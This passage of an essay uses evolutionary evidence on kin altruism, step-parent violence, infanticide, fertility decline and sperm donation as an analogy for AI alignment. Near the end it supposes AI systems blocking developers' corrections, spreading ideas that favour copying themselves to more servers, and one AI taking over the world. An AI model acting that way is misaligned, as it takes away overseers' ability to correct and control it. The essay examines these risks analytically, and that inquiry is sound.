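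In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students held the position on successive days, each time for a different beneficiary whom the experimenters named beforehand. Students earned 40 pence for every 20 seconds. On one day the student kept the money. On the others the experimenters posted a cheque to a parent or sibling (relatedness ½), to a grandparent, aunt, uncle, niece or nephew (¼), or to a cousin (⅛). None of these relatives lived with the student, and all were between 16 and 45, to limit the effect of age on the comparison.

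Hamilton's rule fairly clearly predicts that people should give up sooner for a cousin than for a brother, because each further second hurts more than the last but pays the same, and they discount the recipient's gain by relatedness. On average, the students held out longest for themselves, less long for a parent or sibling, and less again for an aunt or nephew. Contrary to the prediction, they held out as long for cousins as for relatives twice as close, such as aunts and nephews. Men held out longer for cousins than for that closer group, while among women the differences between relatives were too small to be reliable.

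A second experiment, with 40 London students and a better rate of pay, added a best friend and a children's charity. Students again held out longer for close relatives than for distant ones, and for less time still for the friend and the charity. This time there was no reliable difference between their times for themselves and for a parent or sibling. The researchers also ran the exercise in Zulu communities in South Africa, using a tripwire and a stopwatch instead of the infrared beam because there was no electricity. *Kinship and altruism* reports that people in both cultures endured more for closer kin, though not in strict proportion to relatedness.

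The sums were small, at around two pounds for 100 seconds, and the British samples were students. The design also could not separate affection from duty, since a student who thinks family comes first because everyone she knows thinks so would behave the same way. But unlike the sibling questionnaires, the experiment measured real behaviour towards relatives who lived elsewhere. Students who had left home for a university city still did more for a brother than for a friend.

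### Step-parents and violence

The most disputed evidence on parental care concerns children who live with someone other than a biological parent. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson reasoned that if selection shaped parental love for a person's own children, step-parents would on average feel less of it. Small children exhaust and annoy adults, and love usually restrains the anger, so less love should lead to more violence. Daly and Wilson reported that stepchildren in Canada, Britain and the United States faced a much higher risk of maltreatment, above all of fatal beating. Their best-known claim is that step-parents beat very young children to death at more than 100 times the rate of genetic parents.

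Comparing the risk that stepfathers and genetic fathers pose to young children requires the ratio of killings by each group and the ratio of children living with each. In England and Wales between 1977 and 1990, genetic fathers killed 247 children under five and stepfathers killed 131, a ratio of 1.89 to 1. An early survey estimate was that 84 per cent of young children lived with both natural parents and 5 per cent had a stepfather, a ratio of 16.8 to 1. Dividing 16.8 by 1.89 makes the risk from stepfathers about nine times as high. Daly and Wilson later estimated that under 1 per cent had a stepfather, which makes the risk at least 52 times as high for the same deaths, and higher still for fatal beatings alone. The number of stepfathers was not known accurately enough to choose between these estimates.

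Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson, in *Child homicides by stepfathers*, repeated the calculation with police records for 2000 to 2015 and three large surveys of British families. They noticed that police often label the mother's boyfriend a stepfather, even if he lives elsewhere and barely knows the child, whereas the surveys count only men who live in the home. Counting boyfriends who live elsewhere among the killers but not in the population inflates the estimated risk from stepfathers. Stepfathers also tend to be younger than other fathers, and young fathers of either kind are more likely to kill.

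| Risk from stepfathers relative to genetic fathers | Child under 5 | Child 5 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| All fathers in the police records | 16.1 | 1.9 |
| Only fathers living with the child | 11.3 | 1.0 |
| The same, allowing for the father's age | 5.8 | 1.0 |

The claimed hundredfold difference therefore falls to about sixfold for children under five and disappears for older children. But the final row includes only eleven killings of under-fives and three of older children by stepfathers who lived with them, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 12 for under-fives and from well below 1 to above 3 for older children.

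Nobes and his colleagues argue that the difference between the age groups is evidence against Daly and Wilson, since a stepchild is no more closely related to her stepfather at ten than at two. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a toddler cries more than a ten-year-old and is far easier to kill by losing one's temper, and a man who has stayed until the child is ten has had years to grow fond of her. Daly defended the original conclusions in 2022, and Nobes (2023) replied in *Daly and colleagues have overestimated the magnitude of the "Cinderella effect"* that they exaggerate the effect and neglect other causes.

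Swedish records cover mental illness and crime, so they can be used to check those other causes. Temrin (2024), in *Paternal Filicide in Sweden*, examined 174 children under 15 whose fathers or stepfathers killed them between 1965 and 2009. Relative to the number of children in each kind of family, stepfathers killed about twice as often as fathers who lived with the child's mother, and about six times as often when the victim was under five. Single biological fathers killed more than five times as often as fathers who lived with the mother, and ten times as often when the victim was under five, which a lack of genetic relatedness cannot explain. In the wider Swedish population, single fathers and stepfathers had higher rates of mental health problems, violent crime and drug offences than fathers in intact families.

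Temrin also asked why each killing happened, and here Daly and Wilson's account does better. Most of the killings arose from the father's illness or from a conflict with the mother, such as a separation. Only about one in six came from anger at the child, typically for crying or disobeying. Anger at the child was behind eight of the 15 killings by stepfathers, 15 of the 84 by fathers living with both the mother and their own child, and none of the 13 by single fathers. Fifteen killings by stepfathers is a small sample, but the theory predicted this type of killing, and stepchildren were the only group over-represented among its victims.

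I read the two re-analyses together as showing that small stepchildren probably face some extra risk, that it is far below a hundredfold, and that an unknown part of it is due to the kind of man who becomes a stepfather. The risk to any one child is still tiny. In the British records, stepfathers killed about three children under five a year.

The finding matters less to the question of transfer than its notoriety suggests. Selection never favoured equal love for every child in the house, so a stepfather's indifference doesn't show that an old motivation has failed in new conditions. It does show how narrow the motivation can be. Adoptive parents are as unrelated to the child as step-parents are, and Gibson suggests that the contrast between them comes from what the adults were looking for. Adoptive parents wanted a child, while a stepfather usually wanted a partner, who happened to have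 a child already.

### Pets

People also extend parental care to pets. They feed dogs and cats, pay for their surgery, use baby talk with them and mourn them. Puppies share the facial proportions that draw adults to babies, and parental psychology seems to have no mechanism that limits care to human young.

*Thoughts about OOD alignment*, a forum post, treats maternal attachment as a case of alignment lasting outside its original conditions. A reader asked in the comments whether someone who mothers a dog isn't an example of that alignment failing. The author replied that the failure is acceptable because what parents spend on pets hardly ever affects their children's welfare. An AI that looked after people and also had some odd hobbies would be acceptable for the same reason.

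That reply is a plausible impression. Parents' time with children rose for half a century in countries where pets are common, so pets cannot have displaced much of it. Most people would also expect a family to give up its dog if a child were severely allergic to it. A proper test would follow the same households before and after they got an animal and measure the time and money the children received. It would also have to include poorer families, since a vet's bill that a rich household can easily afford may leave a poor one with less to spend on necessities for its children, such as winter coats.

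The spillover of parental care to pets is a mild case because pets need little. It would be more worrying if people could make something that aroused parental feeling more strongly than a child does and could absorb unlimited care.

### How conditional care was among foragers

Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, uses figures from the textbook *The Anthropology of Childhood* to argue that comparisons with modern parents should not assume every baby was welcome in the past. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children to a family and left any others in the jungle. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births (38 per cent) ended in infanticide, according to fieldwork by Bugos and McCarthy cited in the textbook.

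The reasons for infanticide were mostly practical. A mother who moves camp on foot can carry one small child but not two. Ayoreo women commonly had several short affairs before settling with a husband, and they often buried the babies from those affairs immediately after birth. A seasonal food shortage could determine whether a healthy newborn lived.

These numbers need caution. Sotala takes them from a textbook that uses the most striking cases to illustrate how much the treatment of children varies. None of the three peoples is a sample of human ancestors, and twentieth-century foragers in South America faced pressures, including from settlers, that earlier foragers did not. Any population would have struggled to survive an infanticide rate of 38 per cent if it had been sustained everywhere. But even a much lower typical rate would be enough for Sotala's argument that people have always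 weighed children against other things, and that killing or neglecting newborns limited family size long before contraception did.

The timing of the Ayoreo burials also fits what is known about attachment. A mother's bond with a particular baby grows over months of contact, and these mothers acted before it could begin. A woman might bury her first child and raise her third with great devotion, without contradiction. The decision to keep a newborn seems to be separate from the love for a child one has kept, and the two seem to differ in how sensitive they are to circumstances.

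Modern parents do very well by this baseline. The 174 Swedish killings occurred over 45 years, or about four a year in a population of some 1.4 million children. The comparison isn't quite fair to the Ayoreo, because the Swedish count leaves out killings by mothers, and because a Swedish woman who does not want a baby can turn to contraception, abortion or adoption. Still, anyone who argues that parental care was reliable in the ancestral environment and has decayed since would have to explain why known failures of care are so much more frequent among foragers.

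### How much is owed to culture and law

One explanation is that the modern record owes less to parents' motivation than to their circumstances. Swedish parents have food, doctors, child benefit and a police force. Without these, a sceptic might say, parents would return to the old calculations.

Social conditions must affect how fathers and stepfathers treat children, because killings fell over a period in which evolved psychology did not change. In England and Wales, stepfathers killed 131 young children in the fourteen years to 1990 and 50 in the sixteen years to 2015, while the number killed by genetic fathers fell from 247 to 176. The older counts may include suspects whom no court convicted, but that is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 60 per cent among stepfathers. Policy also affects everyday care. Saxbe notes that only about half of American fathers take any paid leave after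 a birth, largely because many employers don't offer it, and that about 44 per cent of workers have no right even to unpaid leave under federal law.

Yet the law mostly sets a minimum. It punishes parents who starve or beat a child, but the hours recorded in the diaries go far beyond anything a court would enforce. Social expectations go beyond the law, and they probably explain much of the growth in fathers' time with their children. But they built on an attachment fathers already had. Within two generations, men came to spend several times as long with their own children, and it is hard to imagine the same pressure getting them to spend an hour a day washing and feeding strangers' children.

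Culture can also work against parental care. Tapirapé parents followed a custom that determined which newborns to abandon. The rule could not have lasted if parental feeling were strong enough to override any custom. The care people give to a child they have already taken on seems to have carried over into modern life with little loss, and some people give it to a child with no genetic tie to them. Whether an adult takes on a child has always varied with food, help, a partner and the neighbours' opinion, and rich countries have changed all four.

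## Why do people who love children have so few of them?

A country's *total fertility rate* is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if, at each age, she gave birth at the rate women of that age do now. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) puts the world's rate at 2.2 in 2024, down from about 5 in the 1960s and 3.3 in 1990. With low mortality and no migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its size in the long run. More than two thirds of people live in countries below that level, including India, China, the United States and Brazil. Low fertility is the main evidence that evolved motivations fail in new conditions. Yet the time diaries show that parents in many rich countries spend far longer on their children than parents did in 1965.

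### How far fertility has fallen

Fertility has fallen in every region. Pew Research Center reports that between 1950 and 2025 the fertility rate fell from 5.8 to 1.8 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and from 6.5 to 4.0 in Africa. Asia's rate is now 1.87, according to Intelpoint's *While Africa's total fertility rate remains the highest in 2025*, and the rates in Europe and Northern America are lower.

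Global fertility may already be below replacement level. The UN's figure for 2026 is 2.23 births per woman, but the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think it misses recent falls in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* gives their corrected figure as 2.19 at most. They put the replacement rate for the whole world at about 2.20, a little above the usual 2.1, because mortality and sex ratios differ between countries. The gap of 0.01 is well within the error of such estimates. Fertility is much further below replacement in several countries that are not among the world's richest. In 2025 it was 1.51 in Mexico, 1.35 in Iran, 1.01 in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand.

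Some of the lowest fertility rates overstate how much family size has fallen. When women postpone having children, births drop for some years even if those women end up with as many children as their mothers had. In 1994, no country with fertility below 2.1 births per woman had an average age of childbearing above 30, but by 2024 two thirds of such countries did. Postponement cannot explain a decline that has lasted half a century, though.

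The United Nations reports that many women in high-fertility countries still become pregnant without wanting to, while people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they would like and remain childless more often than they intended. So part of the decline in fertility may come from obstacles, such as the cost of housing or the lack of a partner, that keep people from having children they still want.

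It is hard to tell how large that part is, because people can tell an interviewer they would like another child without having to act on it. Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in a single financial year. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports that the country's fertility rate nonetheless fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade. Either money isn't the main obstacle there, or the wish for children is weaker than people say. And even a woman who wanted two children and had one wanted far fewer than she could have borne.

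### Wanting sex, wanting children and caring for children

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala distinguishes the desire for sex, the desire to have children, and the desire to look after and protect children, including other people's. People arguing about contraception often treat reproduction as the product of a single desire.

Contraception separates the desire for sex from the desire to have a child and the desire to care for one. Before it, a couple who wanted only sex would usually have a baby anyway, and the baby would then arouse their care. With reliable contraception, most births depend on somebody wanting a child beforehand. Babies still arouse care as they always did, but fewer are born.

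Sotala argues that sex alone was never enough, because a newborn dies without active care. That is true, but it mainly supports the third desire, to care for a child once it is born, and gives little support to the second, to have a child. Ancestors who wanted sex and looked after the babies that resulted would have left plenty of descendants without longing for a child. Natural selection could therefore have left that longing weak, or strong in some people and absent in others, and this would have made little difference until people could choose whether to have children.

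Sotala cites a 2022 poll in which 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted them, and takes the other 78 per cent as evidence of a strong drive to have children. That figure overstates the case for a separate drive, because it includes everyone who has a child, whether or not they set out to have one.

The effort people make to have children is better evidence. The blogger Dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, points to people who freeze their eggs, go through difficult fertility treatment or adopt at great cost. Fertility treatment offers a child without sex, the reverse of contraception. A couple in their third round of treatment cannot be acting out of attachment to a particular child, because there isn't one yet. Other motives, such as a partner's hopes or the fear of being alone in old age, may play a part but are unlikely to explain every case.

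Genes also have some influence on how many children people want. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) cites an American study in which genetic differences accounted for 24 to 76 per cent of the variation in people's desires, ideals and expectations about family size. This helps explain why some people want more children than others, but it doesn't establish that people evolved a desire for children as such, because almost every human attitude is heritable to some degree.

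Culture also matters. *Fertility* (Fernández and Fogli, 2005) studied women born in the United States whose families had come from different countries. Both the fertility rate in a woman's country of ancestry and her number of siblings helped predict how many children she had, even after accounting for her own circumstances. Because these women grew up in the same country, the difference probably came partly from their families' and communities' ideas of a normal family.

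The most plausible reading is that most people want children, that one or two are often enough to satisfy them, and that the number depends heavily on what is usual and affordable where they live. Such a desire does not push people towards having the largest possible family. Dynomight scores how strongly modern people still pursue various ancestral aims and gives "parenting" 7 out of 10, an admittedly made-up number, deducting marks because most people in the West could have more children if they cared more about it. But this score combines how devoted people are to their children with how many they want, and a mother who is as devoted as any other parent may not want a second child.

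### Are small families a return to forager life?

Sotala goes further and suggests that nothing has broken, since foragers limited their families too. People have wanted more children when children were more useful. Foragers' children depend on their parents well into their teens, while farmers' children can soon start work. Large families make sense where relatives share the care and children help support the family from an early age, and people have fewer children without these conditions. *The Anthropology of Childhood* finds this pattern across many societies. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* adds an example from the Kalahari, where !Kung mothers carry their children for longer in areas with many predators, and so wait longer before conceiving again.

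Sotala connects this with the economist Robin Hanson's hypothesis that growing wealth is returning people to the habits and psychology of foragers after a long period of farming. On this view, an evolved way of weighing children against other goods produces small families today for the same reason it did among foragers, and contraception only helped people get past farming cultures' taboos against limiting births.

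The hypothesis is right about one large change, that children in rich countries no longer work and instead cost their parents money for twenty years. It explains the number of children people have less well. Forager women must have raised at least two children each to adulthood on average, or their populations would have died out, and they must have given birth to many more than two for two to survive. If the old way of weighing children now leads to one child per woman in Colombia, where nearly all children survive, it produces a very different result than it did among foragers.

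The pattern of the decline also fits poorly with wealth as the cause. If wealth were the cause, fertility should have fallen first among the rich, with the poor lagging well behind. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, which describes a fall concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Hanson could reply that a poor Colombian today is much richer than a medieval farmer. The two economists find that none of the usual explanations fits the whole pattern, and conjecture that modern life makes it hard to raise a third child and easy to have none. Couples can only have a whole number of children, so a small increase in the difficulty of raising a third can lead many to stop at two.

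A critic commenting on Sotala's essay accepts that people still have the desires they evolved with, but argues that this is the problem, because the same desires now lead to fewer and fewer children. Neither side disputes that the link between these desires and how many descendants people leave has weakened.

### Do fewer children mean more descendants later?

Another reason small families might not be a failure is that parents have limited time and money, so each additional child leaves less for the others. If children who get more of both survive better, marry better and have more children themselves, a couple with two children might end up with more great-grandchildren than a couple with six. Biologists call this a trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) found evidence of one in church registers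 from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland, before health care and living standards improved.

In modern conditions the idea has two versions. In the adaptive version, the advantages of a small family pass down the generations and eventually produce more descendants. In the second, which the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed, people evolved to want wealth and status, and to limit their family size to get them, because in the past rich and respected parents had more surviving grandchildren. Now that nearly every child survives and almost anyone can afford to reproduce, the extra status no longer produces extra descendants. But people still want it, and modern labour markets let parents spend almost without limit on a child's prospects.

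Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested the two versions on 13,672 people born in a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. They used Swedish registers to trace these people's descendants up to 2009. They first compared the effect of growing up in a small family with the effect of the parents' social class. The table gives the advantage in standard deviations, a common scale for outcomes measured in different units.

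| Outcome for the Uppsala children | One or two children in the family, rather than seven or more | Parents in the higher non-manual class, rather than unskilled manual |
|---|---|---|
| School marks | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Entering university | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| Family income as adults | 0.21 | 0.77 |

Small families therefore helped children succeed, especially when the parents already had high status. Much of the advantage lasted into the next two generations, though it shrank. The size of the original family explained 2 per cent of the variation in education among the Uppsala children and 0.3 per cent among their grandchildren.

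The researchers then estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, given their age, sex and number of children so far, and multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the ancestor. A grandson likely to have 1.6 more children added 1.6 × ¼, or 0.4, to his grandfather's score. The total measured how well each of the Uppsala people had spread their genes.

The score rose in almost a straight line with the number of children, whether a person's parents had high or low status, and showed no sign of levelling off even in the largest families. If the adaptive version were right, people with a moderate number of children should have scored best. The number of children alone accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the score. The Uppsala people had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have spread their genes best.

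This was one cohort in one country with a generous welfare state, and nobody assigned the families their sizes. Couples with good health, money and willing grandparents may have had more children and also raised them well, which would hide some of the disadvantage of a large family. But that disadvantage would have to be very large for the true line to peak at two children instead of rising steadily. Goodman and colleagues note that smaller studies in other rich countries, which followed only one generation of children, also found no such peak.

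The results therefore favour Kaplan. Having a small family helps parents to raise successful children but spreads fewer of their genes. The results also help to explain why loving parents have few children, since love is part of the reason. A couple who stop at two so that each child can have their own bedroom and a university education are acting for the good of those children. Where such things are expensive and hardly affect survival, caring for the children one has competes with having more.

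### Why sperm banks have to pay

People could have a weak wish to spread their genes and still have few children, because the money and effort needed to raise children usually outweigh that wish. Gamete donation, which means giving sperm or eggs for other people to use, removes that burden. A sperm donor gives up a few hours, and other people pay for the child's food and schooling and get up at night to look after it.

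Dynomight cites a Dutch man who may have 1,000 biological children through sperm donation. A father's relatedness to his biological child is ½ whether or not they ever meet, so this man may have passed on as many copies of his genes as 500 fathers with two children each. If people cared about spreading their genes, men would compete for the chance to donate. In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm banks have to pay donors. People compete far harder for promotions and places at elite universities.

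Donating sperm or eggs would not work for everyone as a way to have more genetic children. Demand for donated sperm is limited, and if every man volunteered, the average man would have no more children than before. Egg donation also involves hormone injections and a minor operation. But these limits don't explain why people aren't lining up to donate. If people wanted to spread their genes, we would expect them to pay a lot for such a scarce opportunity, but instead donors are paid.

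Dynomight considers the objection that donation is a curiosity, and that birth rates are falling because ordinary people don't care enough about being parents. The objection is right about birth rates, since donors could never make up for the missing births. But donation is a better test of what people want than birth rates are, because it offers genetic success without the usual burdens of parenthood. Adoption offers all of those burdens and no genetic success, yet some couples spend years and large sums trying to adopt, while clinics pay to recruit donors. This makes sense if people want a child to bring up, but not if they want copies of their genes.

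Natural selection could not have produced a desire to donate sperm, because no man in the ancestral environment could father children that way. Donating does not engage parental love either, since the donor never holds the baby, hears it cry or lives with it.

### Is selection now favouring the desire for children?

People who want many children now have more of them than people who don't. If their children inherit the wish, it should become more common, and birth rates should eventually rise again. Genetic differences seem to have had little influence on family size before the modern decline in birth rates. Collins and Page cite a study of Danish twins that found the heritability of women's fertility was near zero at first and reached 0.4 to 0.5 as birth rates fell. One explanation is that a stronger wish for children has little effect on family size when nearly every married woman becomes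 pregnant regularly, but a large effect once women can choose how many children to have.

Collins and Page worked out what this could do to world population. The UN's forecasters had assumed that fertility in countries past the decline would hover around a fixed long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this with an equation that animal breeders use to predict how fast a trait will change:

change in *f* = (*h*² / *g*) × (*θ* − *f*)

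Here *f* is the average number of children per woman and *h*² is the heritability of family size. Each step in the model is five years, and *g* is the number of steps in a generation. The term *θ* is the size of the family that the average child comes from. It is larger than *f* because big families contain more children. If one woman has no children and another has four, the average is two, but every child comes from a family of four.

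The calculation uses an *h*² of 0.3 and a *g* of 6, and assumes that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, for which *θ* always equals *f* + 1. The gain is therefore 0.3 ÷ 6, or 0.05 children per woman, every five years. This raises the forecast for fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21 for the world, and from 1.83 to 2.46 for Europe.

A gain of 0.05 every five years is 0.01 a year, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the average country has been losing about 0.062 a year. If both figures are roughly right, fertility is falling about six times as fast as selection can raise it. Collins and Page assume that no new cultural or environmental change will push fertility down, but they acknowledge that this may be wrong. It has been wrong so far, as ten years ago the UN expected global fertility to fall to replacement level in 2073, and it now expects this in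 2050.

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled a population in which people take some of their preferences from their parents and some of their way of life from others around them. When a way of life with few children appears, it spreads quickly among everyone whose preferences it suits. People who still want large families then make up a growing share of each generation, and fertility recovers. But if new ways of life with few children keep appearing, each can attract some of the people who resisted the last one, and fertility can stay low indefinitely.

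Evidence on how strongly family size runs in families is mixed. *Aggregating the Fertility Transition* (Vogl, 2017) uses data from 40 developing countries and finds that mothers and daughters became more alike in family size late in the fertility decline. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France, the link with parents' family size was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as in the generation born in the late 1920s. Bryan Caplan's *American Fertility Still Runs in Families* finds that the link has strengthened in the United States, but that four years of the general downward trend in fertility more than cancel the effect of growing up with one extra sibling.

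Religious communities with large families might be an exception. Galiani and Sosa, in *Composition Beats Collapse* (2025), simulated ten generations in which parents try to pass on their traditions, and found that groups that have many children and retain them eventually make the whole population grow again. Retention matters a great deal. Suppose women in such a community have three children each, or about 1.5 daughters. If four in ten daughters leave and adopt the habits of the wider society, only 0.9 remain to replace each mother, and the community shrinks unless converts join.

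Even if fertility recovers, the reason may not be that people love children more. Selection favors any trait that increases the number of descendants, so it favors parental love only if parental love has that effect. Collins and Page take no position on which inherited traits lie behind large families. A strong wish for children is one candidate, but so is a lack of conscientiousness, which could make people careless with contraception. Where the inheritance is cultural, a religion with a norm of large families may spread.

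### Would anything correct an AI in the same way?

If an AI's goals drift from its developers' intentions, the developers can retrain it in weeks or withdraw it, and they can target the particular fault they have found. This is a great advantage over natural selection, but it lasts only while developers can recognise the fault and the system does not prevent them from acting. Natural selection corrects human behaviour whether or not anyone notices a problem, but so slowly that the behaviour has been free to drift for several generations. A powerful AI might do irreversible harm in much less time.

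Dynomight thinks culture is much of the reason people still have children. Parents who value family life bring up children who value it too, and without this, birth rates would be even lower. A newly trained AI has no obvious equivalent, and Dynomight fears that if one developed, it would lead AI systems away from serving people. If AI systems could influence one another's goals and arrange to be copied, the ideas that spread best among them would be those that led to more copying. For example, the idea of copying themselves to more servers would spread better than the idea of continuing to serve people.

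That fear depends on AI systems having some control over how many copies of them exist. As long as people decide which models to run, they will probably replace a model that serves them badly, at least where they can tell that it does. If the systems came to make that decision themselves, selection would favour whatever made them multiply, just as selection among people favours large families whether or not love is the cause.

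## By what standard is this a success?

Parents who keep their families small tend to raise children who do well, but they also tend to pass on fewer copies of their genes. Whether their love for those children counts as a motivation that survived in a new environment depends on the *standard of success*, meaning what we judge the motivation against. People who draw lessons for AI from human evolution use different standards, often without saying so. Jacob Cannell measures success by the number of human beings, while his critics measure it by each gene's share of the gene pool. Kaj Sotala asks whether people still have the traits that selection favoured, and a few writers ask only how the children fare.

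### Counting people and counting genes

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell judges success by outcomes. He takes selection's criterion to be something like the number of copies of human genes, and by that measure humans score more than ten thousand times as high as a typical great ape species. It doesn't matter to him that many individuals use condoms or never think about their genes. In any species many individuals leave no descendants, and selection depends on such failures.

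He also argues that if the view he is attacking were right, and a sudden rise in intelligence usually broke the link between what a species wants and what keeps it going, some earlier species should have become intelligent, lost interest in reproducing and died out. We might then find the ruins of dinosaur or elephant cities, but we find none. Humans, the only species known to have made the transition, multiplied enormously. In the AI case, human extinction would be a score of zero, so Cannell thinks an AI as well aligned with people as people are with selection would be a triumph.

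The absence of ruins from an earlier civilization is weak evidence, because we would also expect to find none if human-level intelligence had evolved only once, and nothing else suggests that dinosaurs came close to it. That leaves humans as the only case, and we wouldn't be here to discuss it if it had gone badly enough early on.

The main objection comes from TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous commenter, who points out that selection within a species promotes genes whose *share* of the gene pool grows, whatever happens to the total. In TekhneMakre's example, carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but each copy of A makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects.

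Some invented numbers make the result easier to see. Take 1,000 organisms that reproduce without sex and leave one surviving offspring each. A carrier of A leaves 5 per cent more offspring than a non-carrier, and each copy of A cuts everyone's offspring by 0.02 per cent. However many copies there are, a carrier still leaves 1.05 times as many offspring as the non-carrier beside it, so A's share rises in every generation. The number of copies, *n*, stops growing when

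1.05 × (1 − 0.0002 × *n*) = 1

which makes *n* about 238. By then non-carriers leave only about 0.95 offspring each, and they dwindle until none remain. The population has fallen from 1,000 to 238, and every survivor carries A.

With the effects reversed, a carrier of B leaves 0.95 times as many offspring as a non-carrier, so a newly arisen B dies out. But if all 1,000 organisms carried B, each would leave 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 offspring, and the population would grow by 14 per cent in a generation. By Cannell's count, B is the success and A the failure, even though selection spreads A and eliminates B.

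Something like this happens in real organisms. *The stagnation paradox* (Kokko, 2021) discusses an experiment that has kept *E. coli* bacteria evolving in flasks for more than 30 years. The evolved bacteria generally outnumber their ancestors when the two grow together, but yield fewer cells when each grows alone, partly because the evolved cells are larger. Kokko also gives an example in which a new type is 70 per cent fitter than its ancestor and there is room for only two million organisms. If each type starts with a million, the new one rises to about 1.26 million and the old one falls to 0.74 million. Once the old type has gone, each new organism merely replaces itself, so the new type's higher fitness no longer makes its population grow.

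Selection can even reduce a population. According to *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, aggressive males can out-reproduce their rivals while lowering females' fertility and slowing the whole population's growth. In the extreme case, called evolutionary suicide, individuals' gains drive the species extinct. *Approaches to Macroevolution* cites several potential examples.

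Cannell replies that relative frequency is the wrong measure, because a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten would get a perfect score if it spread to all ten. TekhneMakre answers that selection has no foresight to avoid extinction, so extinction is a failure only by our standards. Cannell also argues that selection among groups and species works against genes like A. TekhneMakre accepts that such selection exists but thinks nearly all the selection that produced human brains was among individuals of one species. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written dialogue between the two, Cannell calls this irrelevant because he thinks humans score highly by any reasonable measure.

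Relative fitness is just absolute fitness on another scale when a population's size is constant, as a commenter on *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* notes. But if the population grows a thousandfold, a gene can have a thousand times as many copies without any change in its share. The growth of the human population is therefore no evidence of success in relative fitness, the measure that matters for selection within the species.

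Even when success is measured by totals, which organisms are most successful depends on what is counted. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (2024) notes that the most numerous species is supposedly a marine bacterium with about 10²⁸ members, while plants, especially trees, make up most of the weight of living things, and algae and grasses account for most of the energy flow. Cannell's comparison with other apes still holds, because humans exceed them in number, total weight and energy flow. Steven Byrnes replied to the same essay that the argument about AI doesn't depend on humans being successful. It requires only that a learning process can reward something without producing a mind that wants it, even if that mind understands what the process rewarded and knows that the process made it. Humans are the only example of such a mind so far.

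TekhneMakre adds that spreading DNA should not count as a success when people do it for other reasons. People developed farming and medicine to get things they wanted, which also produced far more human DNA. To learn what people value, we would have to see what they do when they can get those things without making more DNA. Contraception and sperm donation provide partial evidence, and imagined technologies that replace DNA altogether would be a stricter test.

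Katja Grace uses a still broader standard in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2023). She argues that selection in the widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, ideas and rocks at the bottom of a mountain. Humanity might go on to fill galaxies, which would be a great success by this standard, despite our jumble of prehistoric urges. The essayist Gwern objected that this amounts to group selection, since selection can favour individuals who are driving their group to extinction. Another commenter made a point that matters more for AI, which is that surviving and expanding are useful for almost any goal, so humans' pursuit of them tells us little about whether a particular goal transferred. An AI would probably be good at surviving too, but its developers need it to have a much more specific goal.

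Cannell also acknowledges a limitation of his standard. Humanity can do well even if most individuals fail, because there are so many of them that their failures partly cancel out. If one AI system suddenly took over the world, the comparison would be with a single medieval person who gained control of the world by magic. Cannell guesses a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well for human genes, and calls the equivalent odds for AI a high risk of doom. He considers such a takeover by one AI unlikely.

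By the end of the dialogue TekhneMakre had changed position too, though not towards Cannell's. TekhneMakre no longer thinks it makes much sense to call humans misaligned with selection, because selection doesn't plan and has no goals. The remaining analogy is that a process selected very strongly for one thing and produced minds that try to do another.

### Fitness or the traits it measures

Sotala doubts that selection even favoured a single thing. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he imagines breeding 100 moths for a light colour. At the start, 60 per cent of their colour genes are the light version. He lets all the light moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, and each moth that breeds contributes 100 sex cells to the next generation. The light gene leaves 45 copies for every copy it started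 with, and the dark gene leaves 32.5. These figures are the two genes' fitness. They measure how strongly he favoured light moths, which were what he was breeding for, so it would be odd to say that he was breeding for fitness.

In nature, birds select moths by eating the ones they can see, and the same arithmetic applies. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths became harder to see and more common. When the air cleared, light moths took over again. Sotala describes this as selection for one trait and then for its opposite. Selection doesn't reliably raise average fitness either. A bush that evolves a trunk can shade its neighbours and spread, but once every bush has become a tree, they all shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

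Sotala's view of what fitness means is well supported. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions, including inclusive fitness, and concludes that under each of them fitness measures the intensity of selection, which is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. If so, Sotala argues, we should ask whether people still have the traits that selection favoured. Ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants, and people still care for their children. He attributes small families to other desires that selection favoured. An AI trained consistently towards a single aim might do better than humans, who have many competing aims.

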